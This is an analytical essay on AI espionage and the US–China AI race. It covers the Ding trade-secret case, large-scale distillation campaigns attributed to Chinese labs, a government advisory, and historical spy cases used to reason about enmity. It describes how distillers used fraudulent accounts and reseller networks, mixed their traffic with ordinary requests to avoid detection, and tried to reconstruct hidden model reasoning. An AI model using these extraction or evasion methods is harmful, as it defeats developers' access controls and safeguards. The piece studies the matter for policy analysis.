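In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires that the thief intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew this, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. The theft counts stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day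 less than a year in prison, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), and Ding is appealing.

There is little sign that any of this helped a Chinese laboratory. Ding's lawyer told the jury in a closing argument that "he never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). A defence lawyer has an interest in saying this, but the Justice Department's own account of the evidence is about plans, applications and pitches to investors. Chip designs are also among the hardest secrets to use, and a new start-up had almost none of the absorptive capacity needed to use them.

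The American government still treats the theft as serious. In October 2026 it sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus (a start-up investor) and three entities connected with MiraclePlus under a law aimed at "significant" theft of trade secrets, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Chhabria had called the same theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in the ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

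If the judge was right, the case is more worrying as evidence about Google's defences than about China's gains, because a disorganised amateur was able to copy confidential files for about eleven months. A trained agent with a buyer waiting might have taken more without being caught, and there would be no court record of the theft.

### Millions of questions

A developer distils a model by sending it questions, keeping the best answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. The stronger model can also write practice problems or grade the weaker model's attempts. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, an OpenAI model, and translated them to make 10,750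 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Querying American models appeals to Chinese developers short of chips because they can reuse the answer to one expensive query as often as they like, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters. The American company pays for the computation that produces a good answer.

Unlike the Shanghai researchers, who published their method, the rivals that American companies complain about hide what they are doing. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers.

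Eleven days after OpenAI's memo, its competitor Anthropic put numbers to similar accusations. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its model, Claude:

| Accused company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that would pass Chinese censorship |
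| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the companies bought access from resellers who ran large networks of false accounts, one with more than 20,000 accounts, and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It published totals and patterns but not the underlying logs, so outsiders cannot verify much of the attribution.

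Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Distillation of this kind gives the laggard something new to copy with each advance by the leader, and the laggard does not need a new spy to get it.

In June, Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to senators. It said operators linked to Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, but only about 26 per account per day, no more than a busy customer might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot from any single account.

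### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, went further than the companies had. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges. They add that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

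Their boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of how these companies develop AI. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but the inference is weak because the amount a company takes does not show how much it gained. Most of what the Stasi stole seems to have been useless. DeepSeek's progress had alarmed Americans the most, but DeepSeek accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges in Anthropic's figures.

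The advisory also has a problem with dates. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, the general model on which R1 was based. DeepSeek had released both by January 2025. Most of the twelve came out later:

- Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May.
- Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, appeared in July.
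- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 appeared in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September.

The original R1 cannot have learned from any of these models. The August and September models also fall outside the period the agencies give. Of the models on the list, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps "GPT-4 Mini" were available in time. No OpenAI product has exactly that last name. The list omits OpenAI's o1, the most obvious American source for a reasoning model at the end of 2024.

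DeepSeek kept updating R1 and V3 during 2025, and the agencies may have listed every version under those two names. Later updates could then have drawn on later American models, and the agencies' mistake would be more in the dates than in the accusation. But in that case, the list would reveal little about how DeepSeek built the original R1, released in January 2025.

Just Security reports that Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly connected with DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. This supports the claim that DeepSeek did some distillation before the original R1, but not that distillation was the core of the work.

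The list for Moonshot is also oddly broad. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on. Training on that model's output may be distillation, but it doesn't seem to be theft. The more serious allegation is that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model, to train its own model, Kimi K3.

### Espionage or breach of contract?

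Collecting a chatbot's ordinary answers is hardly espionage, because they are not secret. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competing systems, so a paying customer who trains a rival model on it may be breaking a contract. AsiaOne notes that distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is itself legal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models.

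Some of the alleged campaigns come closer to espionage than that. False accounts are a way to obtain by deception a service that Anthropic refuses to sell in China. Leading models also often work through a problem in a long chain of reasoning, which companies hide from customers except for excerpts or a summary. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of trying to extract and reconstruct this reasoning. If Moonshot succeeded, it obtained a secret in the ordinary sense, even though it did so by asking the model questions.

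Chinese officials reject the broader accusation. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that some of the activity could be intellectual property theft. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development, according to an American official familiar with the exchange. It was open to acting against actual theft but made no concrete commitments.

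The defence is right about the technique but does not explain the fake accounts. Existing American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune, but Just Security argues that the government already has other legal powers it could use.

Prominent American developers now borrow from China too, building products on Chinese models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. But these are open models, which their makers offer for others to use, so this borrowing does not excuse using false identities to get around a ban. It does suggest that Chinese laboratories are making models that Americans find useful.

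In the race models, stolen and bought knowledge have the same effect, but the leader has different defenses against each. Google can keep its chip designs secret, but a company that sells its model's answers cannot keep those answers secret. It can instead check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. A customer suspected by mistake would then get worse answers without knowing why.

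Anthropic also argues that distillation poses a safety risk, whatever its effect on the lead. American companies train their models to refuse requests such as help with biological weapons, and a model that learns only the useful skills is unlikely to pick up the refusals. If so, distillation spreads dangerous abilities faster than it spreads precautions. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is plausible because the developer doing the distilling chooses which answers to train on.

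### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

RAND, an American research institute, counts a model's weights among an AI company's "crown jewels". Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). That warning was not a report of a completed theft.

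The best-known loss of model weights was in 2023, when someone leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on the internet after Meta had offered them to selected researchers. Meta published the next version itself, so we can learn little from the leak about how the theft of a secret model would affect a developer's lead.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice, and one that does has reasons to keep quiet. An intelligence service that obtained the weights would have even stronger reasons. The investor Marc Andreessen has written that he assumes China receives "nightly downloads" of all American AI research and code.

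The distillation campaigns suggest that the companies behind them did not have the weights of the models they distilled. A company with Claude's weights could question its own copy in private, without fake accounts or reseller fees, and could read all of the model's hidden reasoning. It would have little reason to send Anthropic millions of prompts that Anthropic could detect and trace. The Chinese state might still have the weights and not share them, or the companies might have them but lack spare chips to run such large models. Either possibility would also limit how much any theft had narrowed the gap so far.

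### How wide is the gap?

To measure the gap between two countries' AI in months, analysts usually take the trailing country's best model, find the leading country's first model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the time between the two releases.

Rankings from June 2026 allow a rough estimate of the gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis placed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that GLM-5.2 cost about a fifth as much to run. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 some time after GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so by this measure Z.AI was at most about half a year behind.

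The gap with the United States as a whole could be more than half a year, because another American company might have reached the same level before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was already ahead. In a separate ranking of models that build websites, GLM-5.2 came second to Fable. Axios called GLM-5.2 the best-performing model that people could use, because Anthropic had shut off access to Fable after the Commerce Department placed it under export controls.

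The method also measures only how long ago the leader was where the laggard is now. The race models require an estimate of how long the laggard would take to reach the leader's present position, which could be longer or shorter depending on how fast the laggard is moving and how much it can copy.

Test scores may make the gap look smaller than it is. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that foreign companies using distillation could release products that *appear* to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A developer can collect answers to the kinds of problem that the tests contain. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. American laboratories have some, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that the Chinese may well have very good ones too.

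Gan also assumed a lag of about six months in the model of a race in which knowledge leaks. Gan's estimate of how much the follower gained from copying depended heavily on that assumption, so mismeasuring the gap by even two months could greatly change how much of China's progress we attribute to copying.

### How much of the catching up is distillation?

An American official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Each side benefits from its own account, since the American one implies that export controls on chips have not failed and that China's progress is partly stolen, while the other gives Chinese developers more credit for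 their own work.

Anthropic, which saw much of the traffic, takes a position in between. It believes the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Like Anthropic, Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim than the three agencies. He calls distillation "part of the reason".

How much of the lead the US could regain by stopping distillation depends on how much of the narrowing distillation caused. Suppose the American lead would be 12 months without any catching up and is now 6 (both numbers are invented). If distillation is the main reason, meaning it explains more than half of the change, stopping it completely would restore more than 3 months. If it is one of five equally important factors, stopping it would restore 1.2 months. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with an enmity of 0.9 and the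 earlier assumption that dropping all precautions saves ten months, a 6-month lead means a 33% risk of disaster. Regaining 1.2 months would lower that risk to 20%, and regaining 3 months would eliminate it.

The amount of data suggests that distillation does not replace most of the work of building a leading model. The agencies speak of billions of tokens, while companies train their leading models on trillions, so the distilled material is roughly a thousandth of the training data. It matters because developers use it late in training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a capable model to respond in new ways. But somebody has to build that capable model first, as Alibaba had done before the Shanghai researchers added their 10,750 examples. According to AsiaOne, distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

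Better evidence for a large effect comes from where the Chinese models have caught up. The campaigns that Anthropic described concentrated on coding and tool use, and GLM-5.2 did best at coding. The agencies also allege that by mid-2026 Z.AI had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, the model that GLM-5.2 matched. This is what we would expect if GLM-5.2 owed much of its ability to distillation.

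It is not proof, however, because every AI company has been working hard on coding. Customers pay for it, and a computer can check whether a program runs, which makes it easier for a laboratory to improve its model without anyone else's answers. A proper test would compare skills that the distillers targeted with equally popular skills that they left alone, much as Glitz and Meyersson did with East German industries.

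Interruptions could also help, as the departures of Stasi informants did in that study. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 cut off both honest customers and distillers, for reasons unrelated to how fast any Chinese company was improving. If the companies that had relied most on Fable then slowed down more than the others, that would be much stronger evidence than a count of exchanges. The test would be imperfect, because a distiller can keep training on answers it has already saved or switch to another American model.

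China's progress has other causes, though nobody has measured how much they contributed either. Until a few years ago, AI companies published most of their methods, so anyone with enough chips and skilled staff could start from nearly the same place. Employees who change jobs take knowledge with them. Chinese companies have also had access to some American chips, under rules that keep changing. The United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July.

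These causes are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. Good engineers, for example, get more out of distilled data. Anthropic points out that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, and concludes that distillation makes export controls more important. Reuters draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that distillation could undercut the controls by letting Chinese developers draw on American capabilities. Both can be true, because distillation lets a lagging developer do more with each chip, but the developer still needs chips to use it.

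Distillation may also hold back developers who depend on it. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Something similar happened in East Germany, where industries that received more stolen secrets applied for fewer patents. A company that only copies will also find it hard to overtake the one it copies, like the follower in Gan's model.

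On this evidence, calling distillation "one important factor among several" is easier to defend than calling it "the core". It probably explains more of the catching up in coding than in AI generally. It may also explain more for MiniMax and Alibaba than for DeepSeek, if Anthropic's counts reflect how much each company relied on it.

### What forecasters expected

The best-known forecast about AI espionage comes from *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI, meaning AI that can do what people can, to the Chinese Communist Party. He thought better algorithms would soon be worth as much as 10 or 100 times more chips, while he guessed that export controls tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs. He expected the Americans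 to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, so he considered leaks the most likely way for China to stay competitive.

The 24 months ended in June 2026 with China still competitive, but it is unclear whether leaked breakthroughs were the reason. The Ding case, which Aschenbrenner thought was probably "just the tip of the iceberg", is still the main public example of an insider taking AI secrets to China, and it concerned computing infrastructure. Leaks of training methods could easily stay hidden, since one conversation may be enough to pass on a method. But China could also have stayed competitive because its researchers were better than Aschenbrenner thought. He argued that without the next American breakthroughs, China would get stuck when it ran out of text to train on. About seven months later, DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason partly by trial and error on problems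 with checkable answers, and published an account of the method.

Aschenbrenner wrote about protecting weights and algorithmic secrets. Most public accusations since then have been about distillation, which requires neither. The measures he recommended, such as vetting researchers and isolating data centres from the internet, would do little against a rival that poses as a customer.

His most alarming forecast was that any American lead "would vanish" if China stole the weights of a model able to do AI research by itself, just before such models began to improve very quickly. China could then automate its own research, even if it had been far behind. He considered the safety consequences severe, because a lead of one or two years leaves some margin for getting safety right that a lead of one or two months does not. He thought that stealing GPT-4 would do little for China.

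A thief would still need enough chips to run many copies of the stolen AI researcher, so the lead might shrink a great deal without vanishing. Aschenbrenner responds that China may be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. If it can, the stolen weights would become more useful the longer the race continued.

In *AI 2027*, a similar scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, China steals the weights of the leading American model in February 2027, which is still in the future.

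## How the discovery of spying raises hostility

Theft can shorten a lead even if nobody notices it, but it can make a rival hostile only if somebody finds out. Discovery raises enmity, as the race models define it, only if it changes what the victim thinks its rival would do after winning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government sees a 30% chance that its rival would use a victory to dominate it. It puts enmity at 1 if the rival would and 0.2 if it would not, so expected enmity is 0.44. The government then learns that the rival has been stealing its research. If 90% of rivals that would dominate steal research, but so do 80% of the others, the chance of domination rises only to 33% and expected enmity to 0.46. If the government instead finds preparations for sabotage, which 50% of rivals that would dominate make but only 10% of the others do, the chance rises from 30% to 68% and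 expected enmity to 0.75.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with a lead of 0.4, discovering the theft would raise the risk of disaster from 9% to 13%, and discovering the sabotage would raise it to 46%. But the risk rises only if the laggard makes the discovery, because the leader's enmity has no effect on the result. If a leader catches a laggard's spies, any harm from the leader's anger would have to come about in a way the model doesn't include.

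### How a discovery can sour relations

The discovery of spying raises hostility partly by making the victim feel betrayed. This feeling can be strong even when the discovery reveals little about the future, and it should be strongest between friends. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Alan Nunn May thought he was justified in passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union because the country was then an ally. To the other allies, the alliance made his spying worse.

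Material loss creates a more lasting grievance. A company that has lost as much revenue as Kao and Tadepalli found has reason to sue or lobby for sanctions even if it never felt betrayed.

Voters and legislators may also force a government to respond publicly. Officials who would rather deal with a spy quietly find that much harder once newspapers report the case.

The leader's retaliation can then make the laggard more hostile too. If the leader responds to a theft by cutting off chips, visas or joint research, the laggard suffers and may conclude that the leader would treat it even worse after winning. How much the laggard's enmity rises then depends more on the leader's response than on the theft itself.

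### Gouzenko, Nunn May and the control of the bomb

On 5 September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, walked out with more than 100 secret documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada, the United States and Britain. *How the Cold War Began ... with British Help* (Molinaro, 2017) reports that officials thought most of the leaked information did little harm. But they were worried about how far the spies had penetrated government offices, and about Nunn May, the only atomic scientist in the ring.

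The public learned of Nunn May's spying in 1946, the year *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives for its discovery, but the governments had already known for five months. J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, told President Truman about Gouzenko's claims on 12 September 1945, according to CrimeReads. Moscow also learned of the claims almost at once, because Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, was a Soviet agent.

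During those months, plans for international control of atomic energy moved forward. According to Toronto Metropolitan University's *President Harry Truman, British Prime Minister Clement Attlee, and Mackenzie King meet*, Truman announced on 15 November that the United States, Britain and Canada wanted the United Nations to control atomic energy, with inspections. The three countries' leaders knew that Soviet spies had been after the atomic secret, but they still proposed to share it. In December King, the Canadian prime minister, told parliament that the secret must be shared, as TIME reported. Stalin agreed that month to a UN commission on atomic energy, and in January the American secretary of state set up a committee to study how control might work.

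The publicity did more damage. In February 1946 the American journalist Drew Pearson broke the story. According to Legion Magazine, Canadian police arrested 11 people on the 15th, and five days later Moscow admitted that members of its military attaché's staff had received secret information. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, describe a major drop in support for international control among the public and the elite. The news helped those who wanted the military to run atomic energy in the United States. Even scientists, the leading advocates of international control, became less supportive as rumours spread that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge.

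The strength of this reaction had little to do with how much was lost. The *New York Times* pointed out that a Soviet attaché could have obtained much of the material just by asking. Even General Groves, who may have been a source for some of the press reports, later played down the importance of the spying.

The disclosure was also deliberate. King had wanted to confront the Soviet ambassador privately to protect the atomic talks, but British officials objected. They needed public arrests to get evidence against Nunn May, and they wanted Americans to focus on Soviet spying rather than on the British scientist who had done it. William Stephenson, a British intelligence chief, called the defection a "Heaven sent opportunity to put the whole world on warning". In an October 1945 memo, MI5 had considered "an inspired but unofficial leakage to the press".

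Molinaro concludes that the British probably arranged the leak to Pearson, which earlier historians had blamed on Hoover. The evidence is circumstantial, and nobody knows who spoke to Pearson. But British files show that officials foresaw the damage. Stephenson warned that publicity would probably destroy all prospects of better relations with the Russians, and the Foreign Office told the Canadians it would accept the risk. So people who already wanted a firmer line, and found the spy case useful, caused some of the hostility that followed.

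### Did the spies sink the Baruch Plan?

American opinion was already unfavourable before the public had heard of Gouzenko. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. *Public Favors Firm Tone With Russia, No Appeasement, National Poll Finds* (Gallup, 1946) reported that 71% of Americans disapproved of Russian foreign policy. It attributed a sharp turn against Russia in March 1946 to the dispute over Soviet troops who had stayed too long in Iran. The spy arrests were only weeks old, so they may have contributed, but we cannot separate their effect from that of the Iran dispute using this poll.

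The committee also kept working on the plan after the scandal and finished its report in March 1946. Bernard Baruch presented a modified version to the United Nations in June. Historians disagree about how much the spying affected American policy. Katherine Sibley argues that it undermined trust, while Gregg Herken takes the opposite view.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin had been fully committed to a Soviet bomb since August 1945 and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe because their army was shrinking. If that is right, the plan would have failed even if Gouzenko had not defected. International control lost some supporters because of the spy scandal, and that loss might have mattered a great deal if the plan had been closer to succeeding.

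Distrust about spying also affected the plan itself, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them much of what a spy would want to know. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium. The United States would have disclosed nothing comparable at that stage and could still have walked away afterward. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, complained that the United States was asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before deciding whether to continue the game.

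Britain, an American ally, may have been the clearest loser. The Nuclear Museum says that Nunn May's actions led the United States to stop exchanging atomic information with Britain, a ban that became law in the McMahon Act of 1946. That probably overstates one spy's influence, since many in Congress wanted to keep the atomic monopoly anyway. Still, the museum's account is hard to reconcile with Molinaro's view that the publicity campaign left British-American relations unscathed. Britain then built its own bomb. An AI leader that cuts off a partner for leaking secrets could likewise turn it into another competitor.

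### The U-2 and the Paris summit

American U-2 aircraft began photographing the Soviet Union from high altitude in 1956. Soviet radar tracked them, but fighters and missiles could not reach them, and Moscow protested mostly in private. On 1 May 1960 a Soviet missile shot one down, two weeks before the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were due to meet in Paris.

The American government claimed that a weather plane had gone astray. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then revealed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody. President Eisenhower took responsibility for the flights. At the Paris summit, Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped but refused to apologize, and the summit collapsed.

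Khrushchev had known about the flights for four years, so he learned very little about American intentions from the wreckage. But now everybody else knew about the flights too. He had presented Eisenhower at home as a man he could work with, and Eisenhower had now publicly defended flying spy planes over Soviet territory. The damage came through humiliation and domestic pressure, much as the damage from Gouzenko's documents came after the press got the story.

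The affair is also a rare example of a laggard catching the leader spying, since the United States had far more nuclear weapons in 1960. Any enmity it created was therefore the kind that matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But the four powers disagreed so much over Berlin that the summit might have failed anyway, and Khrushchev may have been glad of an excuse. Three years later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests.

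### Intrusions that look like preparations for attack

Hacking can frighten its victim in a way that a stolen document does not. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (Buchanan, 2017) describes the problem. A state that wants to be able to disable a rival's computers in a crisis has to break in long beforehand, but a state may also break in only to learn the rival's plans, or because it fears being attacked. A victim that finds an intruder in its network often cannot tell which motive the intruder has. If it assumes the worst and breaks into the intruder's networks in return, the other side cannot easily tell its motive either.

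Investigators can sometimes work out the purpose of an intrusion from its target. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American utilities and transport systems. There was little worth stealing there, so the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt those systems in a conflict. China denied involvement.

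An AI laboratory is a more ambiguous target, because it has both secrets to steal and systems to wreck. An intruder with enough access to copy a model's weights might also be able to corrupt the data or spoil a training run that had taken months. A government that found such an intruder late in a race would have little time to decide whether the aim was theft or sabotage. By this measure, distillation is among the least alarming ways to take a rival's capabilities, because it only involves sending questions to a chatbot, without entering the company's network.

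### Suspicion of scientists

Hostility can also fall on people who have stolen nothing. Qian Xuesen, an aerospace engineer, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the US government revoked his security clearance over alleged communist ties, then kept him in the country under restrictions for five years. The United States deported him to China in 1955, and China put him in charge of its missile research. In 1966 China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

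Qian's case shows how a leader's fear of spies can shorten its own lead. China got decades of tacit knowledge from Qian, whom no court had convicted of spying. We can't know, though, what China would have achieved without him, or whether he would have stayed in America for good.

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to try to stop technology theft, and ended it in February 2022 after complaints that it treated scientists with Chinese connections as suspects. Several of its cases against academics concerned undisclosed links with Chinese institutions rather than stolen secrets, and some failed. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Gang Chen, an MIT engineer, in January 2022.

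Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities towards the end of the programme. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), they report that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Many of those may never leave, and the pandemic and anti-Asian violence were also frightening people at the time. Still, AI companies depend heavily on researchers born in China, so even a modest rise in departures could set back an American laboratory more than many thefts would.

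### xAI and OpenAI

Accusations of theft between companies can result from hostility rather than cause it. Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in 2018, started a competitor, xAI, in 2023 and was suing OpenAI over its direction by 2024. xAI did not sue OpenAI for stealing trade secrets until September 2025.

xAI's suit accused OpenAI of hiring xAI staff and encouraging them to bring confidential material, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed it in February 2026. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who had left for OpenAI at around the same time (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). xAI then asked for six months to investigate before trying again. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees, and Lin refused it (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied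 Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)).

On 15 June Lin dismissed xAI's revised complaint, ruling that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to take trade secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) explains that asking a new employee to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, and that this time Lin did not allow xAI to amend its complaint. xAI has also sued a former engineer who intended to join OpenAI.

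Nearly nine months of litigation produced no proof of spying by OpenAI, though the rulings leave open whether someone took something from xAI. The litigation also gave each company new reasons to resent the other. But Musk and OpenAI were already competing about as hard as they could, which supports the critic who doubted, in the comments under *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, that industrial espionage changes how hard companies compete.

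### Theft in simulated races

No government has yet caught a rival stealing the weights of a leading AI model, so some researchers have studied how people behave in simulated AI races. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Players usually form two government teams and two technology company teams. Each turn, they choose actions, some of them secret, and the facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

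Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research while the other led in hacking and stole from it. The victims frequently did not learn until the closing turns that their lead was gone.

The facilitators rank such thefts among the most likely triggers of open war, but only some led to rapid escalation. Others pushed the two blocs into negotiations or drew no response. When a losing state did attack, the facilitators' main explanation was that it saw the other side's victory as a threat to its existence. This is enmity in the models' sense, and it would have existed without any spying. The facilitators came to think that the best protection was a prior agreement that each side could keep its own form of government whoever won.

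The games are weak evidence about how real governments would behave. The rules gave every team a score for "cyber power" and the option of acting in secret, so theft was to be expected. The facilitators also designed the game, judged its outcomes and wrote the study, and they filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 sessions. In at least 25 sessions, most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and they may have been acting out what they had read about AI races. Players also didn't face the real consequences of starting a nuclear war. The study doesn't report how often theft led to conflict, or how often conflict broke out without it.

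### Does enmity cause the spying?

Rivals spy on each other because they are rivals, so we would expect spying and hostility to occur together even if discovering spies had no effect. The quarrel between xAI and OpenAI fits this explanation well. Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project fits it less well, because the Soviets were stealing from a wartime ally. But Stalin distrusted that ally, so bad relations may still have come before the spying.

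Discoveries that happened by luck would help separate the two explanations, and Gouzenko's defection is close to an ideal case. He defected because he had made small mistakes at work, his superiors wanted to send him home, and he preferred Canada, none of which had to do with the atomic talks. If discovery by itself made governments hostile, their policy should have hardened in the autumn of 1945, but on atomic control it did not. The timing of the publicity is much weaker evidence, because people who wanted a tougher policy probably chose when to publicize the case.

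A historian could collect many such chance discoveries, from defections, broken codes and lost briefcases, and compare what followed with periods when equally damaging spies went undetected until the archives opened. If relations got worse only after the discoveries, existing hostility alone could not explain the change. The historian would have to leave out spies caught through intensified searches, since governments search harder when relations are already bad. The historian should also use private records where possible, because ministers who condemn a spy in public may be exaggerating their anger.

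A survey experiment could test the same thing more directly. Researchers would give everyone the same description of an AI race and tell a randomly chosen half that the rival had stolen model weights. They would then ask everyone, separately, how bad it would be if the rival won and whether they would support a safety agreement with it. If the news changed only the answers about the agreement, it would have raised hostility but not enmity. Other versions could make the thief an ally, or say that the hackers could also have sabotaged the system.

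Such an experiment would measure how people feel a few minutes after reading a paragraph, which is very different from how a government behaves over several months. It would be most informative if some participants were officials who work with intelligence. They might react much less than the public, as Truman, Attlee and King seem to have done in 1945.

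## When rivals already expect to be spied on

Truman, Attlee and King kept planning to share control of atomic energy for months after they learned of the Soviet spy ring in Canada. GAA attributes this kind of calm to governments having already "priced in" the spies they assume are among them. The phrase comes from financial markets, where traders who expect a company to announce a loss sell its shares beforehand, so the announcement itself hardly moves the price.

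### How far a discovery can change an opinion

We can make this idea exact with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival is hostile, meaning that it would use any advantage to do harm. Suppose also that 90% of hostile rivals spy, and 80% of the others do. Out of 200 rivals, 100 would be hostile and 90 of those would spy, along with 80 of the other 100. If the government finds that its rival is spying, the chance that the rival is hostile is therefore 90 out of 170, or about 53%, up three percentage points from 50%.

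If only 20% of the non-hostile rivals spy, the same discovery is much stronger evidence of hostility. Of the 110 rivals that spy, 90 would be hostile, so the chance of hostility rises to 82%.

The difference comes from how surprising the spy was. The government expected spying with a probability of 85% in the first case and 55% in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of hostility after a discovery can't exceed the prior probability of hostility divided by the probability of the discovery. With a prior of 50% and spying 85% likely, that limit is 0.5/0.85, or 59%, no matter how much more often hostile rivals spy than others do.

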